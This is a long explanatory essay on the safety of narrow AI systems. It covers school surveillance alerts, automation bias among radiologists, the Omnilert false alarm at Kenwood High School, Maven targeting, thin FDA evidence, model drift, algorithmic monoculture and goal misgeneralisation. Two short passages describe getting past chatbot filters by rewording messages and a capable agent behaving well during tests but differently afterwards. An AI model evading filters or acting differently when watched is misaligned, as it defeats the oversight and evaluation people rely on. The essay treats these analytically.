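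Alerts about self-harm can also lead authorities to hospitalise children against their will for mental health examinations. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 such hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Supporters can argue that these children were in serious danger and that nobody else had noticed, but the figures don't show how many would otherwise have hurt themselves. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says many children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging.

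Monitoring also creates a collection of pupils' most private writing. When reporters asked a district in Vancouver, Washington, for records, they received links to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents that anyone with the address could open. At least six pupils had written about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with their gender, and the alerts may have revealed this to school staff.

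Educators say that school surveillance software has saved lives, and officials in Lawrence credit it with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Some of these claims are probably true, since the software can flag a pupil's message to a friend that no adult would otherwise see. But a 2023 RAND report found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, according to Value the Markets' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*, which reprints the Associated Press's findings. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, said that more alerts will not prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond. Suicides are too rare for one district's numbers to show whether the software prevents them. Researchers could compare suicide attempts across the many districts that adopted it in different years, if the districts and vendors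 released their records.

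## Does a human check catch the system's errors?

When a scribe invents a diagnosis or a scanner takes a laptop for a weapon, the usual defence is that a person checks the output before anyone acts on it. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Software and people tend to make different mistakes, so a careful reviewer should catch many of the software's. If a detector misses a share *m* of cancers and a radiologist catches a share *c* of the ones it missed, the share that gets past both is

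$$m\,(1-c)$$

If *m* is 10% and *c* is 71%, only 2.9% of cancers get past both.

But *c* depends on the radiologist's working conditions. A reviewer needs evidence other than the software's answer, enough time to look at it, the skill to judge it and the authority to stop what happens next. Police who confirm a face match by showing the same face to a witness lack independent evidence, and Uber's operator in Tempe had the authority to brake but was looking at her phone.

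### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over their own judgement or other evidence. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

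| Experience | Readers | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced readers, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Someone who accepted every suggestion in the set of 40 would have been right 70% of the time. By the figures in the table, the inexperienced readers would have been right about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones about 71%, so the human check in this experiment made the answers worse or barely improved them.

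The experiment exaggerates the problem in some ways. Few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong in 30% of cases, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the percentages directly to practice. The radiologists also never read images without a suggestion, so the gap between the last two columns combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice.

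AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a University of Nottingham study published in July 2026. Ten readers read 60 mammography cases without AI, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool missed 14 of the cancers, and the median share of these that readers found fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. If a tool misses 10% of all cancers, a fall of that size would raise the share missed by both the tool and the reader from 2.9% to 6.1%.

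The readers were probably experienced. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues from the same team, describes ten readers from the NHS screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. Eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers looked slightly less closely at the cancers the tool missed when they had the tool, with 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. That change seems too small to explain such a large fall. The readers may have looked at the tumour, noticed that the tool had not marked it, and decided that it was harmless.

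The same readers coped better with false alarms. On normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The scores shown beside the marks may explain why readers didn't simply follow the tool. It marked any area that scored at least 10%, so a low score may have reassured readers about an area that had worried them before. On one normal mammogram with marks scored at 35% and 10%, the number of readers who wanted to call the woman back fell from six to two.

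In this pilot study, two thirds of the mammograms showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. Every reader did the round without AI first.

Experience also seems to affect how readers respond to false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in brain scans. When software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the software. Very experienced readers rated it as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports a study from Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice about mammograms in around a third of cases.

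When the software is right, it usefully directs radiologists' attention. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists with AI support found cancers more accurately and spent more of their attention on suspicious areas. If a tool misses 10% of cancers and its users do 32 percentage points worse on those, they need to do only about 3.6 points better on the other 90% to find more cancers overall. Experiments designed around the software's mistakes can't show whether users improve that much.

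### Do doctors lose the skill to disagree?

A reviewer who relies on software for long enough might also get worse at the task without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks possible growths on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials that found a rate of 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it.

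Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so they had already learned to work without help.

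Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular users of the software become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. However, they did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with the software, rose from 795 to 1,382 in about the same length of time. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have hurried. The study has no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they search for growths. Zhou considers this an important gap.

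Another result in the study is also evidence that the patients or the pace of work changed. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software on, still below the 28.4% they found before they had it. Loss of skill could explain the lower rate only if it outweighed the software's help within a few months. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials overstated the software's benefit because doctors had become worse at finding adenomas without it. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used such software.

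The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). Even if the doctors did get worse, there is no sign that they missed more of these, though advanced adenomas were too rare for a precise comparison.

Other studies have not found a decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary from October 2025, discusses a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors at one centre for three years, with more than 4,700 matched examinations. The doctors' detection rate without the software did not fall, and those who had been good at finding adenomas got better. Some of the researchers had helped develop the software. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. A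 hospital can check for itself by switching the software off on random days, as the Polish centres did, and tracking how well its own doctors do.

### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence that people and narrow systems can work well together comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, with full results published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026). Standard screening, in which two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, found 73.8% of cancers. Screening with AI support found 80.5%, with no more false alarms.

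In these percentages, a missed cancer is one that doctors diagnosed between one screening and the next. Screening found 338 cancers and missed 82 in the AI group, and found 262 and missed 93 in the other group. So screening found 76 more cancers with AI, but the number diagnosed between screenings fell by only 11, and that drop could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The trial has not yet shown how many there were of each.

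Automation bias at least did not cancel out the benefit, though, perhaps partly because of how the work was organised. The software gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. A radiologist therefore looked at every mammogram, including those the software scored as low risk, and could call a woman back whatever the score. This gave radiologists a chance to correct the software's misses, which reviewers don't have when they see only what a system flags.

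The software also reserved second readings for the images where a second reader was most likely to find something. If a tenth of the women have the highest score, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, which is 45% fewer and close to the 44% reduction in the trial's interim results. Cancer is much more common among women with the highest score than among all women screened. People who search for something very rare tend to overlook it, so a radiologist who knows that a batch has many more cancers than usual may search it more carefully. The software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images, which helps readers with the tumours it finds even if it makes them less alert to those it misses.

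The trial compared two whole arrangements, so it can't show how much each of these features contributed. A hospital that buys the same software but has one radiologist read everything would be using an arrangement the trial didn't test.

Hospitals can also keep the software's reading separate from the radiologist's, so that neither influences the other. *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* describes an NHS study that replaced the second human reader with AI on 115,973 past screening examinations. Cancer detection rose from 7.54 to 9.33 per 1,000 women. Because the study was retrospective, the AI could not have influenced the human reader. In live use, a person would still have to settle disagreements between the AI and the human reader, probably knowing which answer came from the software.

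### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

In schools, a reviewer's decision has to reach everyone who might act on the alert. Baltimore County's public schools, a separate district from the city schools with walk-through scanners, use Omnilert, software that searches security camera images for visible guns. On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice, holding a bag of Doritos. Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The dispatch time comes from a later lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

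| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police officer assigned to school safety review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's own police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

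At least six police cars came. According to the lawsuit, many of the officers had drawn their guns. They made all four boys kneel, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no gun.

People had looked at the image several times by then. Omnilert's staff checked it first and passed it on, and the company later said it had closely resembled a gun. The lawsuit says the software had given it a confidence of 90%. The district's trained reviewers then recognised the mistake within two minutes, as human review is supposed to do. Superintendent Myriam Rogers had a point when she defended the system by saying that "humans have to verify" its alerts (CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*).

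But the reviewers could cancel an alert only within Omnilert's system. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the case, and the Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police. The principal opened it on a phone, followed the link to the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector found that someone zooming in like this could miss the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the message only after the police had left.

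The principal's doubts also seem not to have reached the first officer. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips* reports that the principal said in a message that the object "might not" be a weapon, but the first officer arrived expecting an armed person. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the lawsuit also claims that the officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

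Adding reviewers makes a system safer only if they must all agree before anyone acts. If any one of them can call the police, each new recipient adds another chance of a mistaken call. Suppose each of 15 people independently has a 1% chance of acting on a cancelled alert. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>15</sup>, or 14%. The inspector recommended that the district reconsider how many people get alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train school leaders and police twice a year. The inspector also warned that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved (WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

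#### How many alerts were false?

Omnilert has sent the district thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector found that fewer than 1% of them required staff to alert the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports this as 99% of alerts being false positives. Most of them probably were, but an alert can be correct without requiring a call to the police, as when the software detects a replica gun in a school play or a police officer's own pistol. Measuring precision would require a record of what each alert showed.

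The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. The inspector counted 9,500 cameras, so each camera would produce a false alarm only about once every two years, but staff would still have to check 12 false alarms a day.

The inspector found no bias in the system, reasoning that the software looks at objects and their movement and does not consider race or gender. But software can make more mistakes about one group without receiving race as an input, as face recognition does. To check for this, the district would have to compare false alarm rates between groups of students. Allen's grandfather, who still believes that race played a part, also asks whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white, which concerns the principal's decision rather than the software.

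On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and several officials and police officers. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that they allege an unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence, and want the court to bar the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on the claims. Omnilert apologised for what the students had gone through and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

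Reviewers can't catch a gun if the software sends no alert. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a classmate in the cafeteria. The school's Omnilert system raised no alarm, so the reviewers had no picture to check. According to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*, Omnilert's chief executive said the software had not failed to recognise the gun, because the cameras had no view of it. A survivor is suing Omnilert over its marketing claims.

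### Maven and the school in Minab

People have even less time to check in war. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video with image recognition. The current system, from the software company Palantir, combines imagery with other intelligence and helps military staff choose targets. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is one target every 86 seconds on average. This average does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams can work at once and planners can choose targets long before a war.

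One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. The main dispute is over the cause, rather than the deaths or the use of Maven in the campaign. Newsweek describes press reports, based on US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November 2026. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), though the company has an interest in saying so.

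"AI chose the school" could mean several things, each calling for a different remedy. An image recognition model might have mistaken the school for a military building, just as a model might mistake a bag of crisps for a gun. A better model or a clearer picture could help with this kind of perception error, but the press reports do not establish that one occurred.

If the intelligence was outdated, the software could have identified the building's outline and location perfectly and still passed on an old record of its use. A more accurate detector would not prevent that error. A human reviewer who consulted the same record would make the same mistake with more confidence, because the software and the record would seem to confirm each other. Catching the error would require independent evidence, such as a recent picture of children in the yard or information from someone who knew the town.

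If somebody did warn that the target was wrong, as reported, then people had the information for a correct decision, but the warning did not reach anyone with the authority to remove the target in time for them to act. At Kenwood, too, people who knew the truth had already entered it in the system. Haste and reliance on software can also reinforce each other, since a commander who wants hundreds of targets a day has a reason to accept a machine's list and less time to question it.

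Maven is also no longer only a narrow system, since it reportedly ran Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. A human could have made the final decision under any of the three explanations. To judge whether that decision was a real check, investigators would need to know what the person who approved the strike saw, how old that information was, how many minutes they had, and whether anyone in that position had ever rejected a target.

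## Why do established narrow techniques still raise safety questions?

Engineers have built image and text classifiers for decades, and the best ones now do very well on tests. But a hospital that buys one still has to find out whether it works on the hospital's own patients. A regulator's approval is weaker evidence of this than many buyers may assume.

### Thin evidence behind approvals

In the US, most AI medical devices reach the market through a route called 510(k). The maker must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, but does not have to test the new device on patients. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined all 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024 and found that 877 had come through this route. The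 older device may also have come through 510(k), so a series of products can descend from one that nobody tested on patients. The rules also allow a comparison with a device that its maker has since voluntarily recalled.

The FDA's public summaries reported a clinical study for 56% of the devices, stated that there was none for 24%, and did not specify for the rest. Of the 505 studies, 193 used existing records, 41 followed new patients without random assignment, and only 12 were randomised trials. The summaries gave no design for the other 259. Only 29% of the studies had separate data for men and women, and 23% had separate data for age groups, so a buyer usually can't check whether a device does badly on some groups of patients.

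An accurate device also may not benefit patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or quality of life. In radiology, 3 of 1,059 devices had a registered trial of any kind.

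These counts are probably too low. The researchers found trials by following links in the FDA's summaries, so a trial that began after clearance or ran abroad could easily be missing. Some devices also don't need an outcome trial. If software measures the volume of a heart chamber, comparing it with careful manual measurements may be enough. The case for a trial is stronger for a cancer detector, since finding more cancers does not guarantee that patients do better. The Swedish screening trial found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer cancers turned up between screenings.

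If untested devices are worse, we would expect more product recalls among them. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked this for the same 903 devices.

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not specified | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Makers recalled devices without a study three times as often as devices with one, but much of this gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other differences. They estimated that a typical device with no reported problems had a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year if it had no study and a 3.7% chance if it had one, with large uncertainty around both figures. Hardware may partly explain why the gap shrank. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of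 standalone software. Equipment can overheat or have a loose connection, so some of these recalls probably had nothing to do with AI.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a stronger link in a largely overlapping list of 950 devices. Devices without clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The analysis adjusted for company type, year and medical specialty, but not for hardware. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Large companies may also have more customers to notice faults.

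Of the 182 recalls in that study, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the usual rate for 510(k) devices. Faults that appear so soon were probably present at launch, and a trial might have found them. A test on stored images would still miss some problems. Ren and colleagues found 31 devices with reports of problems in use, such as people not using the software as its maker expected. Makers had recalled 12 of these devices.

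### Models age

A deployed model's weights stay the same while its inputs change. Windecker and colleagues distinguish changes in the population, such as a town's residents getting older, from changes in the equipment, such as a new scanner. Either can make a model less accurate, even at the hospital that supplied its training data.

Sharon Davis and colleagues measured how the performance of medical prediction models changed over time in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). They trained seven models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. The models remained as good at ranking patients by their risk of kidney injury, but they came to overstate that risk. The error kept growing in the traditional regression models and stayed small in a neural network.

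Suppose kidney injury falls from 10% of a hospital's patients to 5%, and sick patients otherwise look the same as before. A patient the model scores at 30% then has an actual risk of about 17%. If doctors order extra tests for everyone who scores above 25%, some patients will get tests they don't need. A hospital that tracks only the AUC would not notice, because the AUC measures whether the model puts patients in the right order, and it still does.

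Ageing is harder to detect when a system works well. If an alarm leads doctors to prevent an injury, the patient stays healthy and the alarm looks like a false positive. If 60% of alarms are right and treatment prevents half of those injuries, only 30% of alarms will appear right. A developer who retrains the model on these records will be using data that wrongly labels the patients doctors saved as never having been in danger.

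### One model in many places

The Epic Sepsis Model alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals deployed it. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an evaluation in which it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. If 7% of patients had sepsis, about 13% of the patients with alerts had it. The evaluation covered one hospital system, so the rates may differ elsewhere. But hospitals that buy the same model can all have the same weakness, and they won't discover it by comparing which patients the model flagged.

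Researchers call this dependence on a single algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it mathematically in 2021. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), they found that society can be worse off even if the shared algorithm is better than every alternative available to each firm, because all the firms then make the same mistakes.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) gives the example of banks that all assess credit with the same algorithm, so if one bank rejects an applicant, they all do. If three banks each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants, independently of one another, only 0.1% of these applicants are rejected by all three. If the banks then switch to a shared algorithm that wrongly rejects 8%, each bank makes fewer mistakes, but 8% of creditworthy applicants can't get a loan from any of them, 80 times as many as before.

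Independent judgements also give bad applicants three chances. If each bank wrongly approves 10% of them, 27% will find a lender, compared with 8% if the banks share an algorithm that wrongly approves 8%. Whether the monoculture is worse therefore depends on which kind of mistake does more harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, but concludes that several algorithms provide better information than one, as long as each is as good as the single one. For example, a reviewer can use disagreements between two models to decide which cases to look at.

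*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research showing that many tasks have a large number of equally accurate models that disagree about individual people, so using a variety of models need not reduce accuracy. But buying from different companies does not guarantee variety, because their products may run on the same pretrained model. The same paper cites work by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) that supports the idea that systems with shared components tend to fail the same people.

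Simultaneous failures can also overwhelm the people who are supposed to step in. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that knocked out traffic lights. Some Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on, and the company halted its service for the day. So many cars needed help at once that its remote staff apparently could not keep up. If 1,000 cars each need help 1% of the time, independently, about ten need it at any moment, and 25 assistants will almost always be enough. But if one event stops every car, those 25 assistants face 1,000 requests at once.

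Sharing one program across many cars does make repairs easier. Waymo could correct its school bus fault in 3,067 cars with one software update, which would have been much slower if each car ran a different program.

### Filters inside larger systems

The filters that developers add to chatbots are narrow classifiers too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists content classification and filtering among the safeguards that could keep AI systems from generating sexual images of real people without their consent.

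A filter like this faces the base rate problem on a huge scale. Suppose people send a chatbot 100 million messages a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. A filter with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would miss 100 harmful messages a day and block about 100,000 harmless ones, so only 9% of the messages it blocked would be harmful. Recall would also drop if people tried to get around the filter. If each rewording of a harmful message independently had a 1% chance of passing, someone who tried 100 rewordings would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

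The safety of a very capable model can therefore depend partly on a small classifier with the usual weaknesses, including trouble with unfamiliar dialects and new phrasings. Developers can reduce this dependence by also training the main model to refuse harmful requests and by limiting repeated attempts.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act bases most of its requirements on what a system is used for, so an old technique in a sensitive use can face stricter rules than a new one in a harmless use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification among the high-risk uses. Since February 2025, the Act has banned other practices, such as indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build face recognition databases.

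Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout a system's life, check the quality of their data, and keep technical documentation and automatic logs. They will also have to explain the system to the organisations that use it, make human oversight possible, and ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and security. Most of these duties do not apply yet.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
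|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as biometrics, policing, recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The general start date had been 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the duties in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again.

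Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless they are intended for public authorities or their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company can keep selling new copies of an old product. This spares companies the cost of certifying products that may have worked well for years, but it also gives makers of ageing systems a reason to put off a major redesign.

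US rules deal more directly with updates to medical AI. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can submit with its original application a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. Once the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some changes still require a new submission.

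The maker of a pneumonia detector might, for example, plan to retrain it each year on images from new X-ray machines and release the new version only if it matches the old one on a fixed set of test cases. Such a plan removes an obstacle to keeping a model up to date, but it does not make the maker check whether the model is becoming outdated. The test cases can also become outdated.

### Would general-purpose models do better?

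Despite these weaknesses, the 2026 tests described earlier give little reason to replace narrow systems with general-purpose models on accuracy alone. Narrow models beat general-purpose ones by 3 to 14 points at sorting news, sorting violent events and naming objects in photographs, and lost by less than 2 points at judging film reviews. The narrow models had an advantage because they had trained on labels for these tasks, and newer general-purpose models would probably score higher. None of the tasks was medical, so a hospital choosing between a specialised detector and a general-purpose model would need to test both on the same scans.

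The difference in cost is larger. Roitman estimates that a large language model can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision as a specialised one, depending on the models and hardware. The film review prices fit this range, at 68 and 94 times the cost of the cheapest small model. Roitman also gives typical response times of 0.5 to 5 seconds for large models and 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialised ones. A car at 45 mph travels 10 to 100 metres in the time a large model takes to respond, and less than 1.5 metres in the time a specialised one takes.

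Carchidi argues that a safety-critical system must be both accurate and consistent, giving the same output for the same input, and that general-purpose models fall short on both. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so two identical requests can get different answers. Developers can reduce this variation by having the model always pick the most likely token. A fixed classifier normally gives identical inputs identical scores. Its errors are therefore easier to reproduce and investigate, but the classifier also repeats them every time it gets the same input. Carchidi also objects that complex models come without performance guarantees, which is true of narrow neural networks too.

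General-purpose models are also harder to approve. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a non-binding discussion paper about how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such devices can accept almost any input and give different answers to similar inputs. Many also run on another company's model, whose training data the device maker knows little about. Since nobody can test every input, the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how clinicians qualify. A device would first be tested on its medical knowledge and safety, and its maker would then have to show that it works in real or realistic conditions.

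General-purpose models are still useful in this work for tasks that have no labeled data and for double-checking a narrow system's doubtful cases. But replacing many different classifiers with products built on the same few models would make the monoculture problem worse.

### Is narrow AI the safer kind?

Some writers on advanced AI see narrowness as a protection. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that a large collection of specialised AI services could come to outperform people at every task, without any single agent that pursues its own goals. Each service would get a bounded job, such as translating a book or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. People could inspect the results before passing them to the next service.

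Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, also argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) for preventing companies from building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would still allow systems with only one or two of these properties, such as a self-driving car, which is highly autonomous but can only drive. He expects such tools to provide most of the benefits people hope for from AI.

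Both arguments are mainly about people losing control of AI, and on that point they are strong. A mammogram classifier outputs a score and nothing else, so it can't copy itself to another computer or resist being switched off. But a narrow range of abilities does not limit the cost of an error:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{uses} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{share of errors not caught} \times \text{harm per uncaught error}$$

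All four factors can be large for a narrow system. If a detector reads 10 million mammograms a year, misses a cancer in one of every 1,000, and radiologists catch 70% of those misses, 3,000 women a year will have an undetected cancer. Uber's software could only drive, and its failure to predict one pedestrian's path contributed to her death.

Defenders of narrow AI can reply that such errors are limited and correctable. A missed cancer harms one patient and does not make the next miss harder to prevent. The hospital can raise the detector's sensitivity, retrain it or stop using it. The detector will not prevent this, which is an important difference from an AI system that might act to stop people from correcting it.

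The reply depends on somebody noticing the error. Xerox's scanners altered numbers for eight years before the company acknowledged the bug, and nobody knows how many weapons the school scanners miss. Correcting a system also doesn't undo the harm to people already arrested or injured. And errors are less contained when one product runs in thousands of places, or when developers combine services that work well separately but fail together, as two features of Waymo's software did near school buses.

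Drexler's and Aguirre's proposals also face a practical objection. Competition pushes developers towards generality even if narrow systems would be safer, because a company can sell one general-purpose product for thousands of jobs, including ones for which nobody would pay to build a specialised system.

### Wrong answers and wrong aims

Even a simple narrow system that works reliably can be misaligned, meaning that it does a different job from the one people wanted. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, although the hospitals wanted to know who was sickest. More accurate cost predictions would not have solved the problem, because the health system spent less on Black patients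 than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A system can also learn the wrong aim when its developers reward the right result. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Aim" here means only that the agent's actions lead towards the same result from many different starting points, and does not imply a mind.

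Goal misgeneralisation has the same cause as shortcut learning. In the coin game, "reach the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward throughout training, just as shape and position both identified the stars and moons. Testing on more levels of the same kind could not have shown which aim the agent had learned. The remedy is also similar, as Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when even a small share of the training levels had the coin in a random place.

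When a shortcut stops working, a classifier gives wrong answers, and a test on new cases can measure the drop in accuracy. An agent with the wrong aim keeps its skills and uses them to get the wrong result, so making it more capable can make the failure worse. A classifier also gives an X-ray the same score whether it comes from a test or a patient, so a large enough sample of cases gives a good estimate of its error rate. But an agent capable enough to recognise a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards, and more test results would not reveal the difference.
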